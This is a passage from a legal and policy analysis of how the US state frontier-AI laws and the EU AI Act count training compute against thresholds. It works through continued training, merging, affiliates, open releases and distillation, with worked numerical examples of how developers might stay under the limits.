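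A court would have to settle such a dispute. The attorney general would ordinarily have to prove that the count exceeded 10^26, mostly from the developer's own records. The developer would probably cite the Forum's brief as evidence of accepted practice, and the attorney general could reply that the brief comes from the industry whose compute it would be used to measure. The legislatures could avoid much of this by adopting a counting rule or letting an agency write one. In California, the Department of Technology could propose a rule during its yearly review of the definition.

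## Splitting a training run and continuing from earlier checkpoints

A developer must decide which training runs belong to the same model when it counts operations. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sells it. Six months later, it trains the last checkpoint on newer data with another 4 × 10^25 operations and sells the result under a new name. If the company counts each run separately, neither reaches the US states' threshold of 10^26 operations. If it adds them, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the second product is a frontier model.

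The weights are not enough to decide which count is right, because a run that pauses at a checkpoint for months produces much the same model as an uninterrupted run with the same data and settings. Product names and version numbers are no better a guide, since they are commercial choices. Erben and colleagues list the blurring definition of "model" among the recurring problems of compute thresholds. They cite OpenAI's frequent updates, where outsiders struggle to tell a new model from a modified old one. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) suggest in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of single models, but they do not work out how.

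### What the state laws add together

The California Legislature addressed this case directly. Its law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts toward a frontier model's compute both the first run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an existing foundation model. In the example, the total passes 10^26 when the second run is three quarters done. The base model stays at 7 × 10^25, so the company was allowed to sell it without a transparency report.

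The company may become a frontier developer much earlier. The definition covers a person who has started to train a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that planned both stages from the start has arguably been a frontier developer since the first run began, and its budget would show the plan.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original New York law also required a compute cost above $100 million, which would have given developers a second threshold to stay under. The Illinois General Assembly used the same clause in an earlier version of SB 315, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same total for the enacted law. The example's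 total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26 in all three states.

A developer could still argue about the word "material". The clause does not name continued pre-training, which is neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning in the usual sense, so it is probably covered only as one of the "other material modifications". A second run that adds 57% to the compute of the first is plainly material. Forty updates of 10^24 operations each add the same 4 × 10^25 in total, but each is only 1.4% of the base, so the developer could call each one immaterial. It is also unclear whether "material" applies to fine-tuning. Morrison Foerster shortens the Illinois list to "any material modifications", which would exclude trivial fine-tuning, but a literal reading would include all fine-tuning.

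A court would probably add the forty updates together, since the clause covers modifications in the plural and does not require developers to judge each update separately. But the legislatures could have removed the doubt with an express rule against splitting, like the one in US law for bank deposits.

The clause also has no time limit. A developer that adds 5 × 10^24 operations every quarter to a base of 7 × 10^25 crosses the threshold in the seventh quarter, when the model may be well behind the frontier. The developer can reset the count only by training a new base from scratch, which is expensive and produces a genuinely different model.

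### What earlier US texts left open

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the revoked Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counts toward a model's training compute. The company in the example could have claimed 7 × 10^25 for the base model and 4 × 10^25 for its successor, while an official could have insisted on the combined 1.1 × 10^26. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions that might have settled the matter, but the Secretary had not done so when the paper was written.

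SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, addressed fine-tuning but would have missed this case. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a developer could fall under the bill either by training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. The company in the example exceeds the fine-tuning threshold, but its base model is not covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a base model below the threshold would apparently not have counted. On that reading, two runs of 9 × 10^25 operations each would have produced an uncovered model trained with a total of 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

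### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only if, in one instance or in the aggregate, it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. They want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining. They do not want to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training and is very common. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

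They derive the figure from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of scaling laws. They take the test loss L, a model's prediction error on unseen text, to follow a power law in compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

They estimate that the loss varies by about 1% (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to compute. To be 95% sure that extra training has improved a model, one then needs a fall of about 2%. The ratio of compute after the extra training to compute before it must be:

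C₂ / C₁ = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is sensitive to its inputs. With a less noisy test that could detect a 1% improvement, the same formula gives 7% extra compute. With the original test and an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.15, it gives 22%. A pure power law also assumes that the loss can fall towards zero, but no model can predict text perfectly. If half of the loss were unavoidable, the other half would have to fall by 4% to produce the same overall change, which would take about 31% more compute.

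A deeper problem is that the formula gives the smallest detectable improvement in general text prediction, while legislators care about specific abilities, which can improve with much less compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% using about 2% of its original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. So 15% might serve as a cut-off for bookkeeping, but it does not mark the point at which new abilities appear.

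If the 15% rule were a cut-off below which fine-tuning didn't count, it would make no difference in the main example, where the second run adds 57%. It would matter to a developer that adds 1.3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to a base of 8.9 × 10^25. The addition is 14.6%, so the official count would stay at 8.9 × 10^25, although the true total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model under SB 53. A developer that reserved about 13% of its total compute for fine-tuning could reach almost 1.15 × 10^26 while its official count stayed below the threshold. If the fine-tuning slightly exceeded 15% of the base, all of it would count. A developer working on its own model would also hardly need the rule, since it has the logs and can add the numbers.

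Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate their rule by claiming that a 15% cut-off would bring models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations within the US threshold, but this does not follow. Adding 15% gives about 1.7 × 10^25, roughly a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to add 8.5 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the original training. They may have got 1.5 × 10^25 by taking 15% of the threshold, which is the amount of fine-tuning that would count for a base model trained with 10^26 operations.

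The slip undermines one of their supporting arguments, that regulators could easily monitor all the developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations because there were fewer than ten. The rule sets no minimum size for the base model, so a developer could start from a much smaller one and add enough compute to cross the threshold. Their other practical argument still holds, because anyone who reaches 10^26 operations has to pay for most of them, whichever stage they belong to, so small organisations would remain outside the rule.

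### One lifecycle in the EU

In the EU, training the base model in the main example already takes seven times the compute that triggers notification, so splitting the run would not avoid notification. An equivalent example for the EU would be ten times smaller, with 7 × 10^24 operations for the base model and 4 × 10^24 for the continuation.

The European Commission treats both stages as one model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. The lifecycle includes all later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf, before or after the model goes on the market. The provider must therefore keep monitoring its compute after release, and must notify the Commission once it can reasonably foresee that the continuation will take the total past 10^25, which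 may be before the second run starts.

The provider has one counterargument, because Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as compute used "prior to deployment". If the continued version is the same model as the base, the provider deployed that model before the second run began, so perhaps the later 4 × 10^24 operations do not count. If the provider instead calls the continued version a new model, another Commission rule applies. A provider that builds a model from existing weights, including by using them as the starting point for training, must count the compute that produced those weights. The new model's total is then 1.1 × 10^25 operations, all performed before its own deployment. The same rule covers a developer that labels a substantial first run "experimental" and then begins its official pre-training run from the resulting checkpoint.

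The guidelines do not settle how to count compute when a provider develops several models from one base. Suppose the provider uses its base of 7 × 10^24 operations to make a coding model and a general assistant, with 2 × 10^24 of further training for each. If all later development counts as part of one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify. But the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training the coding model contributed nothing to the assistant. By that rule, each product used 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

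The US states count compute along each branch, so the same arrangement at ten times the size gives two models of 9 × 10^25, neither of which counts as a frontier model. That seems fair if the models are separate products, but less obviously so if the developer puts both behind one chat window and sends each question to whichever model is better at it. Erben and colleagues would still not add the compute together, because they think such ensembles rarely have abilities that no single member has. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a project uses, including compute for versions that a developer trains only to pick the best one, so a developer that trained both branches and released the better one would report 1.1 × 10^26.

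### When a new version needs new documents

Treating all versions as one model makes it hard to split the compute count, but leaves it less clear what paperwork each version needs. The European Commission expects providers to keep technical documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle and to assess systemic risks continuously, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A new version does not automatically need its own documentation. At least until the AI Office asks, the provider decides whether an update is large enough to call for a thorough reassessment.

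Notification has a similar weakness because providers notify when a model meets the threshold, which happens only once. If a provider reports 1.2 × 10^25 operations and later continues training the same model to 6 × 10^25, the guidelines do not require it to notify again unless it had successfully contested its classification. The AI Office could learn the new figure from the updated documentation, but would have to request that documentation.

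The lifecycle rule can even postpone duties. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 get a grace period, which the Commission applies throughout their lifecycle. On a literal reading, a version that a company releases in December 2026 still benefits if the company built it on a base it first sold in June 2025. A competitor that trained a new base in 2026 would have to comply at once. A company might prefer to keep extending an old base until the grace period ends in August 2027. The Commission could have avoided this by excluding from the grace period any version trained with substantially more compute than the one on the market in August 2025.

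The US states require documents for particular releases. The continued model in the main example needs a transparency report because it is a new frontier model. Its next update needs one only if the result is "a substantially modified version" of that model.

No state law defines "substantially modified". A large frontier developer must explain in its published risk framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. In effect, the developer writes its own test, which could be based on added compute, benchmark scores or a committee's judgement. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

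Suppose a developer requires a new report for any update that adds more than 10% to a model's compute. It then makes ten updates of 5% each and compares each version with the one before. No update triggers a report, yet the last version has used 63% more compute than the version in the original report. The developer would avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, and a legislature could require that comparison in a single sentence.

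A lenient test faces some limits. The developer has to publish it, review the framework at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. An attorney general could also argue that "substantially modified" has an ordinary meaning that no company can redefine. But large developers can be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep the test vague, because a precise test is easier to violate.

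### Merging several models

Developers can also combine several trained models, most simply by averaging the corresponding weights of models with the same architecture. Merging takes almost no compute, so the merged model's compute count depends on how much of the original models' training compute it includes.

A developer could train ten models with 10^25 operations each and combine them into a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues call this a bootstrapped model, because it starts from existing weights, and ask whether its compute should count as 10^26, the sum of its components, or 10^25, the compute of the largest component. They recommend counting only the largest component by default, because the combined model mainly draws on abilities the components already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and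 they would reconsider if evidence of this emerged.

For averaged weights, however, the same researchers recommend the sum, counting any shared base only once. Ten independently trained models of 10^25 operations each would therefore count as 10^26 if the developer averaged them and 10^25 if it used them as the experts in a larger model. A developer close to a threshold would have a reason to prefer the second method. The maximum is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own principle that all compute directly updating the final model's parameters should count, because they concede that the compute used in these techniques does update them directly.

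The European Commission's guidelines make no such distinction. A provider that merges weights, averages them or uses them to initialise a new model must include the compute used to train them. This suggests adding together the compute used for each set of weights. The guidelines do not mention sets that share a base model, but the base was trained only once, so the natural reading is to count its compute once.

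| What the developer combines | Sum of all components | Sum with shared base counted once | Largest component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models of 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| One model of 9 × 10^24 and nine unrelated models of 8 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Three versions of one 6 × 10^24 base, each with 1 × 10^24 of further training | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |

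Taking the maximum keeps the combination of one model of 9 × 10^24 and nine smaller ones under the EU threshold, even though it used eight times that much compute. The three closely related versions exceed the threshold under the simple sum because their shared base is counted three times. Counting shared compute once avoids both errors.

The sum overstates what merging achieves. Erben and colleagues report that merging independently trained models does not increase capabilities proportionally, so ten merged models of 10^25 operations each are unlikely to match one model of 10^26. Merging is therefore a poor way to evade a threshold, and using the sum may burden developers who merge for ordinary reasons. In the EU, these developers can notify and then argue that their models are well behind the most advanced ones. Overcounting a few merged models still seems a smaller mistake than making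 the rule easier to game.

The state laws do not mention merging models. Their clause on counting compute uses the singular for both "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model". A developer that merges ten models could therefore pick one as the preceding model and treat the merge as a modification that took almost no compute. A state attorney general could respond that the list of what the count "shall include" is not exhaustive, and that all ten runs trained the weights in the final model. Adding "or models" to the clause would help, provided legislatures also required developers to count the training of each model.

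Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this method saves 20% to 76% of the compute, so a model that would take 10^26 operations from scratch would need only 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25. They recommend that regulators adjust for the saving. The Commission's rule on existing weights already counts the compute used to train the smaller starting model, but it does not add the operations that the developer avoided. Adding them would require regulators to estimate hypothetical operations instead of counting actual ones, and the range of estimates is too wide for a legal test.

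### Dividing development among affiliates and partners

Suppose a parent company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary continues the training with another 4 × 10^25. California counts affiliates' revenue together, but its definition of a frontier developer has no similar provision for compute. The definition covers a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the threshold. The two companies together exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but each used less than that on its own.

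The continued model may still be a frontier model, since its compute count includes the original training run and the clause does not specify who must have carried out that run. Read literally, the law could then cover a model that has no frontier developer. The revenue rule does not close this gap, because a company must already be a frontier developer before its affiliates' revenue can make it a large one. An attorney general could reply that a parent that owns the chips and directs the work has itself used all the compute. This argument is reasonable, but California could make it unnecessary by adding "together with its affiliates" to the definition of a frontier developer.

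New York's law comes closer to closing this gap because it defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 don't include "person". In New York, a parent and subsidiary that follow a common training plan would probably count as one person, with a combined 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Two unrelated companies that agreed to divide the work would probably count as one person too. The state would need evidence of the agreement, such as a contract, shared staff or a joint compute budget.

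In the EU, the rules for further training depend on whom the company is working for. If the subsidiary continues the training on the parent's behalf, its work counts as part of the parent's lifecycle, and the same applies to a contractor hired by a provider. When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though it may choose the consortium itself. A company that continues the training for itself falls under separate rules for downstream modifiers.

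Casper and colleagues would count several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, to stop them from passing checkpoints to one another. They note that this works if the companies have a contractual agreement. Two companies with only an informal understanding could fall outside this definition, so New York's wording is stronger.

### Releasing a base model and then building on it

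Casper and colleagues would also exempt the compute behind open models that a developer downloads for free from others. Records of that compute are often poor, and anyone can start from the same model. They recognize that a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing the weights of its own half-finished model, downloading them again and counting only the compute it used afterwards. They therefore suggest that regulators still count the compute behind a developer's own recent open releases, for example those from the six months before work on the new model begins.

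Under that rule, the company in the main example could publish its base model in January, begin work on the continuation in August and report only 4 × 10^25 operations. It would have to give competitors its base model and lose half a year, which few frontier companies would accept. But a company that publishes its weights anyway would lose only the time. It could also dispute when work on the new model began, because Casper and colleagues count data curation and testing as development, and a company may do both long before a training run.

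The time limit is hard to justify for a developer's own models. A company has records of its own training runs, so it doesn't face the difficulty of tracing other people's compute. California, New York and Illinois do not exempt open weights in their definitions of a frontier model, and they require a developer that builds on its own published base model to count all of the earlier compute, however old. A legislature that wanted to exempt open models from the count could limit the exemption to models not trained by the developer, its affiliates or its partners.

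## Distilling a smaller model from a larger one

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can become much more capable than its own training compute would suggest, so a law that counts only that compute may not cover it. When a company continues training a model or merges several, the old weights end up in the new model, and a rule can count the compute used to train them. A student need not contain any of its teacher's weights.

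Developers mostly distil to save money, since a student model with a fifth of the teacher's parameters costs roughly a fifth as much to run. This makes threshold gaming hard to spot, because a company that distils to stay under a threshold does the same work as one that distils to cut its server bills.

### The cost of each step

The developer first trains the teacher in the ordinary way. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters (P) and trains on 15 trillion tokens (D). Training then takes 6 · P · D = 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the US states' threshold of 10^26.

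The developer then runs the teacher on a large set of prompts and saves its answers, usually discarding the poor ones. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 · P · D operations, where P is the teacher's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it generates. For a teacher with 500 billion parameters, one trillion tokens take 10^24 operations and ten trillion take 10^25.

Finally, the developer trains the student. A student with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations.

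If the teacher wrote all 10 trillion of the student's training tokens, running the teacher took more compute than training the student. The student's compute count is 6 × 10^24 for its own training alone, 1.6 × 10^25 with the compute the teacher used to write the tokens, and 6.1 × 10^25 with the teacher's training as well. If the teacher wrote only one trillion tokens and the other nine trillion were ordinary text, the three counts are 6 × 10^24, 7 × 10^24 and 5.2 × 10^25.

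Developers can also distil without having the teacher generate text. They feed it existing text and record the probabilities, called soft labels, that it assigns to every possible next token. After "the capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, and the student learns to reproduce both numbers. This takes about as much compute as generating text, since the teacher still performs a forward pass for each token. In another variant, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, so the teacher's work depends on the student's current abilities.

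### How much ability a student keeps

Pistillo and Villalobos collected measurements published up to the end of 2024 and concluded that reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Among the language models they cite, TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, and DistilBERT was 40% smaller. Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Their reinforcement learning examples include a 2018 experiment on "kickstarting", where trained agents teach a new one. The student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In work on "reincarnation", which reuses earlier agents in a similar way, the savings were 10 to 15 times for matching the old agent but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

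These figures do not all measure the same thing. A student that is ten times smaller than its teacher may also be much weaker. For a compute threshold, the relevant figure is how much compute the developer would have needed to reach the student's level without a teacher. The most relevant result for language models in the collection comes from MiniLLM, a 2023 experiment in which the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

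At that rate, the student in the example performs like a model trained from scratch with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold. With a tenfold reduction in training compute, it would perform like a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, more than its teacher used. That is implausible for a student that mainly imitates its teacher, so a tenfold reduction is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical value.

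More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 7 billion scored 55.5%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 71.5%, 62.1% and 49.1%. On both tests, the 32-billion-parameter model kept about nine tenths of R1's score and the 7-billion-parameter model about seven tenths. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter base model, without R1's examples, the model scored only 47% on the mathematics competition.

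This kind of distillation uses very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the larger student on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. Pre-training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes more than two thousand times as much. But these students had already received general training from their original developers, and the tests covered the reasoning skills that the examples taught, so the scores do not show that a student keeps nine tenths of its teacher's abilities overall.

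### What the EU counts

When calculating a student model's training compute, the European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to run it, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. In the example, the student reaches the threshold once the teacher has written four trillion tokens, so the provider must notify if the teacher wrote all 10 trillion but not if it wrote only one trillion. Discarded tokens also count, so a developer that keeps one in four reaches the threshold with only one trillion teacher-written tokens in its training set.

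The rule therefore depends on how much compute it takes to run the teacher, which is a poor guide to how much the student learns. A sparse teacher that uses only 50 billion parameters per token can generate 10 trillion tokens with 10^24 operations, a tenth of what the dense teacher needs, even if its answers are just as good. The student would then stay at 7 × 10^24 operations.

The rule can also catch models that nobody would call advanced. A student with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, needs 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. If the dense teacher generated all of those tokens, the student's total rises to 1.05 × 10^25, and the AI Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models. The provider would have to contest the classification. If the provider trained five students on the same data, each student's total would have to include the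 full 10^25 operations used to generate it, because the guidelines do not let providers divide that compute among several models.

A provider that uses soft labels might claim that it generated no synthetic data, because the text was already on the internet. This claim is weak because the larger model's probabilities are new and unpublished, and the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

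Excluding the teacher's training from the count does not help a developer that reuses the teacher's weights. Some developers make a student by removing parts of the teacher and then distilling to repair the damage. Because this student starts from the teacher's weights, its count includes the 4.5 × 10^25 operations that trained them. A student that starts from random weights and scores just as well can stay under the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid notifying therefore has a reason to start from random weights, even where cutting down the teacher is cheaper.

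The exclusion is also worded too broadly. It applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and "parent" here means the teacher. The two coincide in self-distillation, where a model writes answers and then trains on the best of them. Read literally, the exclusion would let a provider leave out all of the model's pre-training compute, since that compute trained the parent model. A model pre-trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would fall far below the threshold after one short round of training on its own answers. The Commission cannot have intended this, because its general rule includes any compute that directly updated the model's parameters. It could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to compute that did not train the model's own weights.

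Erben and colleagues would treat the two main forms of distillation differently, counting the teacher's compute when it supplies soft labels but not when it generates text that other models could use equally well. In the example, the student's counted compute would be 1.6 × 10^25 with soft labels and 6 × 10^24 with generated text, although the teacher performs the same number of forward passes. They justify the difference by classing soft labels as signals tailored to one model. But a fixed teacher gives the same probabilities for the same text whichever student is learning, so a developer could store and reuse them. The justification works only for the variant in which the student generates text and the teacher grades it. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition encourages developers to design around it, and this one would encourage them to switch from soft labels to text.

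| Counting rule | Teacher wrote 10 trillion tokens | Teacher wrote 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only (narrow reading of the US state laws) | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Student's training and running the teacher (European Commission) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^24 |
| All three costs (Casper and colleagues, for a developer's own unpublished teacher) | 6.1 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

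### New York's deleted clause

Neither AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 nor the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's earlier version of SB 315 mention distillation. Distilling a larger model into a smaller one is not a modification that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", so the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total under either text.

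It is less clear whether the compute used to run the teacher counts, and for larger models this could decide whether the student is a frontier model. Suppose a teacher with 1.5 trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so the teacher is a frontier model. It then generates 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^25 operations, and a student with 400 billion parameters trains on them, using 4.8 × 10^25. The student's own training uses less than half the threshold of 10^26 operations, but including the compute used to generate its data brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the developer argued that generating data is not part of a training run, the California attorney general could cite SB 53's instruction that courts interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

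In the version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed in June 2025, the definition of a frontier model also covered any model produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model, if the student's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The teacher had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost.

If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The clause would therefore have covered some students trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute in the main threshold. The 400-billion-parameter student would have been covered because it would have cost about $67 million. The cost limit exempted anyone who spent a few hundred dollars training a small model on a giant one's answers.

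But the clause had several gaps:

- "Compute cost" meant only the cost of the final training run, so the cost of running the teacher did not count. At the same prices, one pass of DeepSeek's method for its 32-billion-parameter student costs about $1,100.
- The student had to be "smaller" than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The bill did not define either phrase, so a developer could argue that a student with nine tenths of its teacher's score was not equivalent.
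- Only supervised learning counted as distillation. A developer that used the teacher to grade a student during reinforcement learning could have disputed coverage.
- The teacher had to qualify under the first part of the definition. A developer could have distilled a frontier model into a medium-sized one and then distilled that into a third model, which the clause did not clearly reach.

The duties also applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that spent $8 million on distilling someone else's model would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have affected companies that distilled their own frontier models.

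The amended law no longer contains the clause. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's version of the amending bill, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that does not mention distillation. Cooley lists the deletion among the changes that brought New York into line with California. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which contains the definitions that take effect on 1 January 2027, has only the compute test. The original act was due to take effect on about 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, so the clause may have been in force for about a week.

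The deletion could make New York's law weaker than if the legislature had never considered distilled models. If the attorney general argued that the law covered a distilled model, the developer could reply that the legislature had adopted a clause covering such models and then removed it. A developer could not make that argument in California. New York's new office could still require companies to report which models supplied their training data, but its power to make rules implementing the law probably does not let it widen the definition of a frontier model.

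### DeepSeek-V3

In the best-known example of leaving out the teacher model, DeepSeek put the direct cost of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, at under $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that V3 owed much of its ability to distillation from the stronger R1, and that the figure excluded R1's training. DeepSeek had not published R1's development costs. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much greater, and that similar accounting rules for thresholds would encourage developers to move spending into exempt activities.

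The omission is real, but its size is unclear. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The total would reach the EU threshold only if training the teacher took about twice that amount.

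DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model, and V3 learned from an internal model of the R1 series. Adding all of the published R1's compute to V3's would therefore count the V3 base twice. This case shows that a cost figure can mislead when people repeat it without its caveats. It is not an example of threshold gaming, because the EU's duties did not yet apply and V3 would probably have been below the threshold.

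### Whether the teacher's training should count

The main argument for counting the teacher's compute is that developers of equally capable models should have equal duties. If one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations and another uses a teacher to reach the same capabilities with 6 × 10^24, the two models pose the same risks to the public. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies on this basis. The law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. With a tenfold saving, the thresholds would be 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the US.

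The first remedy covers the 100-billion-parameter student in the EU because its teacher used 4.5 × 10^25 operations. It also covers a one-billion-parameter model that someone fine-tuned on a few thousand of the same teacher's answers. Without a minimum size or cost, like the one New York had, the rule would cover thousands of models that pose no unusual risk.

The second remedy depends on how much compute distillation saves, which nobody knows well. A tenfold reduction is based on the upper end of the evidence, while MiniLLM's saving of 2.5 times would put the EU threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10^24 operations. The law would also need to define a distilled model. Text from chatbots is now common on the internet, so most new models learn a little from older ones. A developer would have to know whether its threshold would fall tenfold if another model had written 1% of the training text.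 Pistillo and Villalobos argued that regulators could cope because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024. They conceded that the number could grow quickly, since distillation is cheap and a team of six had built Orca.

Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's compute to the student's, because training the teacher was an integral part of the project. This is easy for a company that trained both models and has both sets of logs. It also removes any advantage from shifting compute from the student to the teacher.

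One objection is that if a developer distils ten students from one teacher, the 4.5 × 10^25 operations are counted ten times. This matters less than it seems to, because the laws compare each model with the threshold separately. Developers already have to count a base model's compute in every product they build from its weights.

A better objection is that the sum exaggerates what a small student can do. This method would count more than 5 × 10^25 operations for the 8-billion-parameter student, although a model of that size cannot hold everything its teacher learned. A product built on a base model's weights starts with all of the base's abilities, while a student gets only what it learns from its teacher's outputs. The duties would fall most heavily on the small, cheap models that compute thresholds were meant to exempt.

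The Commission's compromise avoids the worst of this overcounting but doesn't reliably distinguish strong students from weak ones. The Commission can partly compensate by designating models below the threshold. The US states lack that power, so they need a distillation clause more than the EU does. New York was right to tie the clause to the teacher's legal status and set a minimum cost, though the legislature would have had to include the cost of running the teacher. Whether a developer must also declare a teacher that it never releases depends on how each law defines deployment.

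### Distilling another company's model

A developer can also distil a model that it can reach only through another company's paid service, by sending prompts and training on the answers. The developer does not know how many operations the other company used to train the teacher model, and often does not know how large that model is.

Distillation is now a subject of dispute between the US and Chinese governments. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). They have a point, since American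 companies also distil their own models and distillation is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this may be breaking a contract.

Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side gave a measurement, and both have an interest in the answer.

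The accusations concern contracts and national security, not thresholds. A Chinese company that sells a distilled model in the EU still has to work out its compute count. The European Commission lets it exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which it has no way of knowing, but it must include the compute used to write the teacher's answers. Suppose it bought one trillion tokens of answers for a student that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. The total is 7 × 10^24 if the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, and 10^25, which is the threshold, if the teacher uses two trillion. The company would have to guess the teacher's size, and a low guess would be hard to disprove.

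Casper and colleagues suggest estimating such compute from its price. If the developer paid $2 per million tokens, the trillion tokens cost $2 million. At $2 an hour, that sum would rent an H100 for a million hours, which at 40% utilisation gives about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. The true figure is probably lower if the seller made a profit and higher if it sold below cost, but an inspector can at least check the invoices. Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for development cost, because a developer always knows what it paid, even if it may not know how much compute went into what it bought.

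If the teacher's weights are public, the developer can run the model on its own chips and directly measure the compute this uses. The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for open models would then cover the teacher's training.

A company that broke its supplier's terms has a further reason to keep poor records, because a note in its compute estimate that a trillion tokens came from a competitor's service would be useful evidence in a lawsuit. The AI Office could instead ask the teacher model's owner, which knows the model's size and may have logs of what each customer bought. Those logs will be less useful if the buyer spread its purchases over many accounts under false names.

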